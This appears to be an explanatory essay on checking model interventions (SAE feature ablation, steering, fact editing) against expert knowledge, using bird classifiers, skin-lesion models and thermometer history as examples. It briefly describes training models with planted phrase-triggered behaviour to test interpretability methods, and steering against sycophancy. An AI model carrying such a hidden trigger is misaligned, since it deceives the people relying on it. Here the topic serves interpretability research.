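# Using domain expert knowledge as ground truth for validating model interventions

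## Model interventions and the question of whether they mean anything

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of numerical steps. Researchers can stop the series partway, change some of the numbers and let the rest run. An intervention is any deliberate change to a model's internal activations, its input or its weights (the numbers it learned in training), made to see what effect it has. Interventions nearly always have some effect, but it is harder to tell whether the effect means what the researchers think it means. One way to find out is to check whether the result fits what taxonomists, physicians, chemists or biologists already know.

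In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) intervened on a classifier that had labelled a photograph of a bird "Blue Jay". They selected the wing and found that the internal feature that stood out there also responded to blue feathers in other pictures. When they suppressed that feature and ran the classifier again, the label changed to "Clark Nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue plumage. The researchers describe this change as consistent with ornithological knowledge.

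The model was a simple classifier for 200 bird species, built on CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It correctly classified 79.9% of its validation images. A public demo lets readers repeat the edit. The edit is limited evidence because it is a single qualitative example, with no count of how often such edits produce a species that an ornithologist would accept. It illustrates the method very well, though, because all the parts are visible.

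### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

CLIP's image model cuts a photograph into small square patches and represents each patch at each layer as a list of numbers, called activations. The version that Stevens and colleagues used has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each list. They worked on the activations at layer 11, near the end.

A single number in the list rarely has a single meaning, and the same one may rise for several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a network represents more concepts than it has numbers to spare, and it does so by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of a slot of its own. On that view an activation vector h is a sum,

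h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each f is the direction for one concept and each a is the strength of that concept in the present input. Almost all the a's are zero for any one input. A feature, then, is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers think stands for one concept.

Nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to find them. Its encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list of feature values z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

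z = f(E h + b₁)

ĥ = D z + b₂

E and D are tables of learned numbers, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and f is a simple function that, in the basic version, sets negative values to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes the total size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The SAE in the blue jay case had 24,576 features, 32 for each of the 768 numbers, and was trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs.

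Training doesn't name the features, so people name them by looking at the images that activate each one most. A name like "blue feathers" is therefore a guess at first. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that a coherent set of example images may not establish that a feature influences what the model does, which is a good reason to edit the feature and see whether the model's behavior changes. Editing can also make the guess more precise. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs an image after raising or lowering a feature. In one case, raising the feature brightened a tail toward white, a more specific property than the example images had suggested.

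An SAE can also reconstruct activations well but miss the features in them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen, so they knew which features an SAE should find. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as happens in real data, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance.

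### The edit, step by step

With a trained SAE to hand, suppressing a feature takes six steps.

1. Encode. Run the model as far as the chosen layer, take the activation h and compute its feature values z.
2. Record the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, which is whatever the SAE failed to capture.
3. Modify a feature. Change one entry of z, for instance to zero, and call the new list z′.
4. Decode z′ into D z′ + b₂.
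5. Add the error back, which gives the edited activation h′ = D z′ + b₂ + e.
6. Compare outputs. Let the rest of the model run from h′ and set the result beside that of the unedited run.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, survey 138 studies of SAEs in language models and explain why the error has to go back in. Without it the model would receive the SAE's imperfect copy in place of the original, and the output might change simply because the copy was poor. With it, everything except the edit cancels:

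h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

If the researchers change only feature j, from zⱼ to zero, the model receives its original activation minus zⱼ times column j of D. They therefore know exactly what they removed, but the resulting activation, h′, may be one that no real photograph would produce.

### Four ways to intervene

Ablation sets a feature or component to zero. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) ablate a feature in a skin-lesion model that misclassified a melanoma when the word "regular" appeared across the image. The feature responded to text, and setting it to zero restored the correct class. Their tool has a slider that multiplies a feature's value by 1 + m, so m = −1 removes the feature, m = 0 leaves it unchanged and m = +1 doubles it.

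Steering means raising or lowering a feature, or adding a direction to the activations, while the model runs. Doubling a feature is one example. With language models, researchers often compute a direction v from examples and add a multiple of it to the activations h, so that h′ = h + cv. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave Meta's Llama a list of English words with their Spanish translations in the wrong order, so that "dog" might appear beside "gato". They then added a direction averaged from correctly paired lists, and the model moved back toward correct translation.

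A weight edit changes the model's learned numbers, so its effect lasts after the run is over. Researchers use methods such as ROME and MEMIT to replace one fact with another, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) uses both in its experiments. The typical goal is to make a model act as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, an example also used in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025). Researchers can also swap a fact without changing the weights. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by copying feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" during the run, where a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan.

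A counterfactual input is an altered input given to an unchanged model. The melanoma picture with a word laid across it was one example. Labarta and colleagues also used images in which a woman replaced a man, and CLIP's predictions of the person's job shifted toward lower-status professions. In medicine, a second program often alters a scan until the classifier's answer changes, and clinicians then judge the altered scan.

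### Why a changed output is not enough

In all of these examples, the output changed in a way that makes sense. But a large enough intervention almost anywhere in a network will change the output, and some of those changes will look sensible. The obvious control is a sham edit, an intervention of the same size that should have no specific effect.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, ran such a control by comparing a direction meant to make a language model less sycophantic, meaning less ready to agree with a user against the facts, with 320 random directions. They scaled each direction so that it disturbed the model's answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real direction moved their behaviour score by 4.23. None of the random ones matched that, but one in twenty moved the score by about 2.35 or more, so a shift of 2 reported without a control would have meant very little.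 For a harder comparison, they rebuilt the direction 320 times from the same examples, randomly flipping which answer in each pair counted as the good one. Four of the rebuilt directions beat the real one, and all four pointed much the same way as it did.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a cleaner result. Real steering directions increased the target behaviour by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.001 for random directions of equal size. Shih and colleagues found that selectivity depends on the model. Llama responded selectively to the intended direction, while Qwen, a model from Alibaba, responded to several other structured directions of the same size. A sham edit is therefore worth running every time, because researchers can't predict its result from how the real direction was derived.

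Part of the trouble is that an intervention can be much larger than the natural differences between activations. Shih and colleagues measured how much activations differ between a prompt with correct examples and one with shuffled examples. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as large as that difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. At the natural size, steering did very little. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many intervention methods push activations outside the model's natural range, and mentions experiments that multiply feature values by as much as 15. This is sometimes harmless, but sometimes it probably triggers behaviour that no real input would.

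SAE features have the same problem. The score on the Paris and Tokyo test averages two things, whether the targeted fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. Korznikov and colleagues obtained 0.72 with ordinary SAEs and 0.73 with SAEs whose directions had to stay near their random starting values. Completely random directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62. The test involves learning which features to swap, and with tens of thousands to choose from, some combination will probably score well whether or not any of them represents a country. The blue jay edit changed only one feature, so this is less likely to explain its result.

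A successful edit is also weak evidence of where in the model a concept sits. Wang and Veitch started with 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads (components that move information between words), which a standard method had identified as the location of truthfulness. With the usual edit, those 16 easily beat 16 random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set, the random heads often did just as well, so they had looked weak only because the edit had not been optimized for them. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads chosen at random, and five of those matched the effect of retraining the whole model. Weight edits show a similar gap. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, measurements of where a fact seems to be stored explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in edit success after accounting for the choice of layer.

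An edit may produce the right answer by a route that the model does not normally take. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration by Makelov and others, in which the edited direction combined a component that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with another that could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second, and the answer changed as predicted. How often this happens in practice is disputed, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence about a model's mechanism. For stronger evidence, they also want tests of alternative pathways.

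People still find a responsive model persuasive. Labarta and colleagues interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers who had used their slider, and six of them based their trust on how the model responded to it. One participant corrected a mislabelled picture on the fourth attempt without identifying the fault or the feature responsible.

Sham edits can show that an effect comes from changing one particular direction and not from any change of the same size. But they cannot show that "blue feathers" is the right name for that direction, or that a nutcracker is the right answer once the blue is gone. The name came from images that activate the feature, and the only test of it is the label the classifier gives after the edit, so the scoring uses nothing from outside the model.

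In one of their experiments, Shih and colleagues could work out the correct result of an intervention because they had designed the task. They trained models on a puzzle in which each move updates a hidden state by a fixed mathematical rule, then altered a model's internal record of the current state without changing the visible text. Under the rule, exactly one state can follow the altered one, and the model produced it 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, against about 2% with comparable random edits. When they changed the upcoming move, the model's answer changed to match. This is much better evidence than a plausible new label, and it depends on someone knowing the correct consequence of the edit independently of the model.

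No one designed a rule for which bird a blue jay should become when its blue is removed. But ornithologists know a great deal about which birds resemble each other, as physicians do about scans and chemists about molecules. What can that knowledge add to the test of an edit that the model's response cannot?

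## What ground truth means, and the kinds that experts supply

To score the blue jay edit, someone has to decide which species would count as a correct result. An ornithologist might accept a nutcracker and reject a flamingo. That decision becomes the ground truth, the answer assumed to be correct when scoring a result. The edit passes or fails based on that answer, even if the ornithologist was wrong.

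Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the term "ground truth" to remote sensing in the 1960s, where it came to mean a measurement made on the ground, as opposed to an interpretation of data collected from far away. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, contrast the general meaning, information known to be true from objective evidence, with the usage in AI, where ground truth is the data used to teach a model what to predict. The AI usage doesn't require the data to be true. Ground truth is better understood as a role that an answer plays in a test. A radiologist's reading is ground truth when researchers score a classifier against it, but not when they check the reading itself against a biopsy result.

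One task can also have several ground truths. Högberg and colleagues describe a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. Its developers then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes, and a newly trained model reached 92%. The two sets of classes are equally true, and the better choice depends on which distinctions matter for landing a rover. Similarly, if any member of the crow family counts as a correct result for the edited blue jay, more edits will pass than if only a nutcracker does.

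### What anchors an expert's answer

Experts supply ground truth in several forms, which differ mainly in what would have to go wrong for the answer to be wrong.

| Kind | Where the answer comes from | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist's judgement | One trained person's reading of the case | A mistake, or a different answer on a different day |
| Panel consensus | Agreement or an average among several specialists | A habit or assumption that the whole panel shares |
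| Curated annotation | An entry in a database or guide that specialists maintain | An old, simplified or poorly supported entry |
| Calculation from accepted theory | A law or formula applied to known inputs | Inputs that are off, or a case where the theory fails |
| Direct measurement or perturbation experiment | An instrument, a tissue sample, or the effect of changing one thing in the real system | A faulty instrument, or conditions unlike those in question |

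These kinds are listed roughly in order, from answers that rest on a person's judgement to answers that rest on measuring the thing itself. The order is not a strict ranking of quality, since a careful panel's answer can be better than a careless measurement.

Measurements involve human choices too. Högberg and colleagues give the example of a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars, which counted a crater as fresh only if pictures showed the site before and after the impact. A recent crater with no earlier picture did not count as fresh, whatever it looked like.

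Curated annotations can hide such choices from later users. A popular dataset for testing classifiers labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous based on an Audubon Society field guide. It puts mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, a sensible precaution for anyone who might eat them, but doesn't record which ones they are. If an edit made a model classify one of these mushrooms as edible, the test would count that as an error even though nobody knows the right answer.

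A perturbation experiment is the closest match to a model intervention, because both change one thing and measure what follows. When biologists switch off a gene in a cell, they learn what that gene does there, and researchers can compare this with the effect of suppressing a related feature in a model. A database entry about the same gene may be based on such an experiment or on much weaker evidence.

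All of these differ from planted answers, which researchers know because they put them there. For example, researchers can train a model to behave in a set way whenever a certain phrase appears, then test whether an interpretability method finds that behaviour. The puzzle that Shih and colleagues designed also had a known answer, because only one state could follow from the edited one. Högberg and colleagues mention a medical version, in which researchers inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans to see how well neural networks and people would detect them. The researchers knew where every artificial nodule was, whereas no radiologist can be certain where every natural one is. But planted cases may be unlike anything that occurs naturally, and only someone who knows real tumours can judge whether the artificial ones resemble them.

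### One dataset, several kinds

A single dataset can contain most of these kinds of ground truth in one column. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited skin-cancer classifiers with the help of dermatologists in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They filtered one set of images from ISIC, a public collection of magnified skin photographs, keeping 20,260 pictures of melanomas and of harmless growths that resemble them. The diagnoses attached to these pictures had very different origins.

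| Basis of the diagnosis | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Examination of tissue | 13,072 | 64.5% |
| Repeated imaging that showed no change | 3,704 | 18.3% |
| Expert consensus on a single image | 1,207 | 6.0% |
| Confocal microscopy (high-magnification imaging of living skin) with expert consensus | 712 | 3.5% |
| Unspecified | 1,565 | 7.7% |

A single accuracy figure for this set would combine agreement with pathologists, with people looking at a photograph, and with labels of unknown origin. Even the tissue diagnoses involve judgement, because a pathologist has to read the slide, though a slide is much better evidence than a photograph of the surface.

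Scoring each group separately helps, but the groups also contain different kinds of growths. A lack of change over time is evidence that a growth is harmless, so the repeated-imaging group should contain few or no melanomas. Doctors tend to take tissue from growths that worry them, which probably makes the harmless cases in the tissue group harder to classify than average. A classifier could therefore do worse on the best-supported labels because those cases are harder.

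More reliable labels can also cover a narrower range of cases. DeGrave and colleagues used a second set of 889 ordinary clinical photographs, whose diagnoses they consider less reliable because these may not be based on tissue examination. That set includes a variety of skin tones, while the ISIC images show mostly light skin.

### What a label leaves out

A label records a conclusion, such as "malignant", but not how the expert reached it. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, argue that this omits much of what makes someone an expert. They distinguish "know-what", the knowledge experts can put into words, from "know-how", the practised skill experts use to reach a judgement. A radiologist compares a scan with earlier ones, considers the patient's history, orders another test or asks a colleague. A model trained only on the conclusions may match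 them closely and still do the job badly, especially where the conclusions were uncertain.

Their evidence comes from 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital in 2019. They followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, who were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. All five had impressive published scores. A tool for estimating the age of a child's bones had an AUC of 0.989, and one for reading mammograms had 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists. (AUC is the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) When the hospital tried the tools itself, all five disappointed. One manager complained that a brain-tumour tool's outline "takes half the scalp with it". While looking for the cause, the managers began to doubt their own labels. One, discussing bone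 age, admitted to having no idea how good the experts were.

It's unclear whether the missing know-how caused the failures. If training on experts' opinions was the problem, tools with firmer ground truth should have done better. The developers of the mammogram tool had used biopsy results, and those of a breast-ultrasound tool had used pathology or a diagnosis after a year of follow-up. Both tools also disappointed, but the hospital scored them largely against one radiologist's judgement, a weaker standard than the developers' own. A manager who reviewed the mammogram results found many cases where the model was wrong and many where the radiologist was, so a poor score in that trial can't show which of them was at fault.

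Some of the failures also have simpler explanations. The brain-tumour tool had learned from clean research images, and the hospital's scans were messier. Uncertainty about where tumours end can't explain why the tool included half a scalp in its outline, since no expert would count scalp as tumour. Some of what Lebovitz and colleagues count as know-how was ordinary information that study designers had withheld. Radiologists who read mammograms for the study did not see the patient's earlier images, which they would always consult at work. Developers could supply those images without anyone having to put a tacit skill into words.

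The study is good evidence that a high score against expert labels may not carry over to another hospital. It is weaker evidence that missing know-how was the reason, because it didn't test any tool both with and without that know-how. The distinction between labels and know-how still matters for model edits. The label on a photograph of a blue jay doesn't record how much the blue plumage contributed to the identification, which is what the edit concerns. An ornithologist may well know this, but someone has to ask for it in addition to the label.

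### How the first thermometers were checked

Several of the managers complained that they had no gold standard, only other radiologists. Physicists once had the same problem with temperature, because they had no reliable thermometer to check the first one against.

The philosopher of science Hasok Chang wrote a book about how scientists learned to measure temperature, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, explains the problem they faced. An experimenter wants to know a quantity X, temperature, but can only observe another quantity Y, such as the height of a liquid in a tube. To infer X from Y, the experimenter needs a law, X = f(Y). But testing that law would require values of both X and Y, and nobody can measure X yet.

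Even when all were set to read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings in between. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc used calculation to test which thermometer fluid was most accurate. He mixed measured amounts of hot and ice-cold water, calculated what the temperature of the mixture should be, and compared the result with thermometer readings. On a scale where water boiled at 80, a mixture calculated at 40.0 read 38.6 on mercury, 33.7 on alcohol and 19.2 on water. Mercury came closest, but the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. The chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption, and testing it properly would have required a trustworthy thermometer.

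Henri Victor Regnault, whose results appeared in 1847, set a weaker requirement, that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, as they must if the type is accurate. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 354.0°C and another, made with different glass, read 360.5°C. Two air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. The test needed almost no theory of heat, so a critic like Dalton had little to reject. Regnault's air thermometers did contain small mercury thermometers, to correct for the air in some thin tubes, but the tubes held so little air that errors in the correction hardly mattered.

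Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. People use a standard they know is imperfect to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the original. They first trusted early instruments because the readings roughly matched the sensation of hot and cold, and later trusted the instruments over sensation where the two conflicted. Chang compares this to wearing scratched glasses and still being able to see the scratches through them, according to NYU's notes on a later chapter.

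Regnault's test could rule out an inconsistent type of thermometer, but it could not prove that a consistent one was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that inaccurate measurements may agree because they share a bias. Chang accepts that nobody can directly check closeness to the truth, and so judges progress by qualities such as consistency, accuracy and scope.

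### Scoring against an uncertain standard

An expert standard can likewise be useful without being perfect, but its errors change what a score means. Suppose that every question has a yes-or-no answer, that the expert is right with probability q and the model with probability p, and that their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

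Lebovitz and colleagues cite estimates that diagnostic errors affect 10–20% of cases, so q might be 0.9. A perfect model would then agree with the expert only 90% of the time. A model as accurate as the expert, but with independent errors, would agree 82% of the time and might be mistaken for a worse one. A model that had also learned the expert's mistakes would agree 100% of the time and still be wrong in 10% of cases. Agreement is therefore hard to interpret without estimating how often the expert is right and whether the model makes the same errors.

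The history of thermometers suggests how to get such estimates. The counterpart of Regnault's check is to give the same specialist the same case twice. If the answers differ, the standard is unreliable even before it is used to test a model. Estimating q requires a more reliable answer for at least some cases, one that should not depend on the judgement being tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated. The thermometer itself relies on expansion, so it is first calibrated against a gas thermometer. For skin lesions, dermatologists could diagnose growths from photographs alone, and their diagnoses could be compared with pathologists' earlier findings on the same growths.

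When no firmer answer exists, as with bone age, Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths and scoring the model against each. If an edit succeeds by one reasonable standard and fails by another, the result depends largely on which standard is chosen.

### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" can be misleading. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can find the feature that stands for a given concept, such as "Portuguese" or "pharmaceutical dosing". Each agent wrote short texts, saw which of 131,072 SAE features in one of Google's Gemma models responded, and submitted one. The best of ten agents, Kimi K3, scored 65.82 overall, compared with 85.56 for "Expert".

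"Expert" refers to a set of 20 reference features, one for each task, not to a specialist who took the same test. Some are presets from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of model features. For the others, the curators used six texts that expressed the concept and six that didn't to find candidates, then checked the candidates on 20 more texts. The procedure doesn't require subject specialists, such as a pharmacist to judge dosing or a Latinist to judge Latin.

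The scoring also favours the reference. The curators used the evaluation texts when choosing the Expert features, so Expert's near-perfect 98.92 for telling a concept apart from other material is partly a score on the texts that helped to select it. Another third of the overall score is

Rank = 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp)

where r_f is the submitted feature's average position when all features are ordered by how strongly they respond to the concept, and r_exp is the Expert feature's position. Expert scores 100 by definition.

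On the Portuguese task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a different feature from Expert's. Both features separated Portuguese from other texts perfectly, and Sol's was slightly better at making the model reply in Portuguese, with a steering score of 88.8 against 85.0. But Sol's feature was on average about 49 times further down the list, which gave it a Rank of 3.97 and an overall score of 64.2 against 95.0. It is therefore a poor answer to the question of which feature responds most strongly to Portuguese, though a good one for making the model produce it.

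The steering score doesn't depend on the Expert features in this way, because Tan and colleagues measured each feature's effect directly and compared it with an unedited run and a random direction. The best agent averaged 31.47 on steering against Expert's 57.75, and the Rank formula did not cause that shortfall.

"Expert" is a curated annotation, and a reasonable one for testing how well agents search. But the expertise behind it concerns the model's features, not pharmacology or Latin, so matching it would not show that a feature fits what a pharmacist means by dosing. In the task on clinical symptom reports, an agent running GLM-5.2 chose a feature that responded strongly to a patient history containing no symptoms, apparently because the feature tracked the format of clinical documents. A simple comparison text exposed that mistake. But testing whether a feature distinguishes a symptom,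 which the patient reports, from a sign, which the doctor observes, would require comparison texts from someone who knows medicine.

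## What an expert's agreement can and cannot show about a model

An ornithologist who looks at the blue jay edit may well agree that a jay without its blue would resemble a nutcracker. Researchers could take that agreement as support for any of three claims:

- The output is plausible, meaning that it makes sense to someone who knows the field.
- The interpretation is faithful, meaning that the edited feature carries the concept in its name and that the model normally uses it to reach its answers.
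- The fact is true, meaning that blue plumage really is a large part of what separates the two birds.

The ornithologist can judge plausibility directly and has good, though fallible, grounds for judging truth. But faithfulness depends on the classifier's internal computation, which knowledge of birds doesn't reveal.

Any one of these claims can hold while the others fail. For example, researchers might suppress a feature they have named "enlarged heart" in a chest X-ray classifier. If the diagnosis then changes from heart failure to healthy, a radiologist may find the change sensible. But the feature could actually respond to traces of portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to leave their beds, and this patient could have heart failure with a normal-sized heart. The change would then be plausible even though the feature was misnamed and the new diagnosis was wrong.

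An explanation can be faithful to a model without matching medical knowledge, as with the skin-lesion model misled by the word "regular". Ablating a text feature corrected the model's answer, which is good evidence that it had been using the text. But a printed word isn't a sign that a growth is harmless, and no dermatologist would accept it as one.

A model's answer can be true even if an expert would reject it and the edit that produced it had nothing to do with the subject. Suppose a random change to a mushroom classifier makes it label a species poisonous. Every field guide calls the species edible, so a mycologist would reject the label, but chemists later find a toxin in it.

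### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confused two qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

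Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also ruled out scoring explanations against answers that people supply. Such answers reflect what people think the model should do, but a method should explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

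A measurable benefit to users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. In one fictional example, a program highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with that reasoning.

The case against asking an expert "is this what the model is doing?" is convincing, but experts can still help test the model. An ornithologist can predict how removing the feature for blue should change the model's output, and researchers can then check the prediction. A mismatch would be ambiguous, because the ornithologist is predicting what a competent classifier would do. The feature may represent blue accurately in a model that has learned the wrong thing about which birds are blue.

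A model's agreement with an expert is also ambiguous. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assumed that two models give the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Inferring a model's reasoning from its agreement with an expert relies on much the same assumption, with the expert in place of the second model. This assumption is far too strong, since a student who memorised the answers and one who worked them out can hand in identical papers.

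*Rubrik's Cube* (2025) quotes a 2021 definition by Jacovi and Goldberg in which a plausible explanation is convincing "regardless of whether the model was correct or whether the interpretation is faithful". This separates plausibility from both truth and faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on language models' explanations of their own answers had overemphasised plausibility. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that researchers often measure plausibility badly, by comparing the model's explanation with a single human one and ignoring how much the human knew. It recommends allowing several valid explanations and asking domain experts to validate the measures, which experts can do.

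Faithfulness has proved harder to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions, so their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of these, sufficiency, is how much the model's score falls when it is given only the part of the input that the explanation picks out, and a small fall is good. Another, comprehensiveness, is how much the score falls when that part is removed, and a large fall is good.

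Suppose a classifier gives "Blue Jay" a score of 1.0 for a whole photograph, and two explanations point to the wing and the head.

| Explanation | Score with only this part visible | Score with this part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wing | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Head | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The wing is better on sufficiency, because the score falls by 0.4 when only the wing is shown and by 0.6 when only the head is shown. The head is better on comprehensiveness, because hiding it lowers the score by 0.3, while hiding the wing lowers it by only 0.1. This could happen if the tail were the same blue as the wing, so that the classifier could still use that color when the wing was hidden.

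Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single idea with some choices left open, and that the purpose of an explanation should help settle them. Jacovi and Goldberg had taken a similar view in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), which ties faithfulness to the causal story people attribute to an explanation. Researchers who edit a model therefore need to say whether they mean that the feature is enough to produce the behaviour or that the behaviour depends on it.

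### From a sensible result to a named feature

When researchers cite expert knowledge in support of an edit, the argument usually runs as follows:

1. Suppressing feature F changed the model's output from A to B.
2. Experts say that removing concept C would change A to B.
3. Therefore, F represents C.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. If F represents C, then suppressing F should produce B, but other things might produce B too. The argument also needs the premise that nothing else is likely to have turned A into B. The less probable the match was under the alternative explanations, the more it supports the conclusion.

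One alternative explanation is that the edit damaged the model in a general way. A classifier that has lost some information about a photograph will probably choose a similar species rather than a random one, because similar species were already its next most likely choices. An ornithologist would find many of those mistakes sensible. A plausible result is therefore weak evidence when the model's ordinary mistakes are plausible too, and an expert looking at one result can't tell how often sham edits would also have produced a nutcracker.

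The feature might also represent a correlated concept that the researchers overlooked. Blue jays have a crest as well as blue feathers, and Clark's nutcrackers have neither, so removing a crest feature could change the label in the same way, and the ornithologist would approve of that too. In the original example, the feature also responded to blue feathers in other pictures, which makes the crest a less likely explanation. But the feature might still represent a particular shade, or a texture that blue feathers tend to have.

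The white-tail feature in *From Activation to Intervention* raised the same problem. Its example images were also consistent with a feature for tail pose, tail prominence, or flight. The reconstructed image narrowed down these possibilities, which a changed species label would not have done.

The same work measured how much a verbal description reveals about a feature. An AI model received a description and two similar images, and had to pick the image that activated the feature more. On two collections of bird photographs, it was right 59–63% of the time (guessing would give 50%). With example images that did and didn't activate the feature, accuracy rose to 68–73%, and reconstructions of edited images added another one or two percentage points. The pairs were deliberately difficult, so a description may work better on ordinary images. Even so, experts who judge an edit by the feature's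 name may be judging something rather different from the feature.

A reconstructed picture of an edit can help identify a feature, but the edit may not have changed that feature exactly as intended. When the researchers edited features of individual image patches, the feature they monitored moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. When they edited features of the whole image through groups of patch features, it did so 87.0% of the time.

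The edit may also push a feature outside the range of values it takes on real inputs. Setting a feature to zero is less likely to do this, because an SAE feature is already zero on most inputs, although zero may still be unusual for a photograph full of blue feathers.

### A tired player and a game computer

A system can also contain information that it doesn't use. For example, someone who plays a complicated video game while tired reacts late, misses jumps and spends longer in menus. This behavior leaves traces in the computer's memory, which stores the character's health and position and the time of every button press. With enough recordings, someone could probably find a weighted sum of memory values that predicts whether the player is tired. A sleep physician could examine the players and confirm that the prediction is right.

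But none of the game's programs computes tiredness. The programmers wrote rules about health and jumps, and the numbers in memory reflect the player's tiredness because the player's actions affect them. The physician's agreement shows that memory contains information about tiredness, but not that any program uses it.

Changing the memory doesn't necessarily resolve this. If the weighted sum depends mainly on button times that the game records but never reads again, changing them will have no effect on play, and researchers will rightly conclude that the game doesn't use them. But if it depends mainly on the character's health, lowering the health will make the game harder, the character will die more often, and the physician may agree that this is how a tired person's game looks. The edit has then changed something the game uses, but it is the character's health, not the player's tiredness.

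To distinguish the two, researchers would need cases where tiredness and poor play don't occur together, such as a tired expert who plays well and a rested beginner who plays badly. If the game responds to the character's health in the same way for both players, tiredness adds nothing to the explanation.

The same thing can happen with biological data. Suppose a program does nothing but store each species' DNA as a list of letters, each coded as a number. Closely related species share more letters, so distances between the lists will roughly follow the evolutionary tree, and a taxonomist could recover much of the tree from them. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that even a random projection of the lists into far fewer numbers would roughly preserve these distances. A structure that a taxonomist recognises may therefore be in the model only because it was in the data.

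### Testing whether a model uses a feature

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tests these worries experimentally, starting with two features that Ferrando and others published in 2025. Both are in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One responds to the names of people, places, films and songs that the model can recall facts about, and the other responds to names it can't. Raising the second feature makes the model more likely to decline to answer, for instance by replying that it doesn't know who directed a film. One might conclude that the model uses this feature to determine when to decline.

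Che and Li first confirmed the original findings. On 800 names, the known-name feature separated known names from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.874, and the unknown-name feature did so with an AUC of 0.745. On 400 questions about unknown names, steering with the unknown-name feature raised the model's refusal rate from 33.0% to 79.0%.

They then checked how large the edit was. Without steering, the feature had a median of 4.8 before thresholding and never exceeded 31.7 on the 400 questions in this check. Steering raised it to about 118. They set the feature at the last word-piece of the name to either 15.5, near the top of its ordinary range, or 117.8.

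| Value of the unknown-name feature | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
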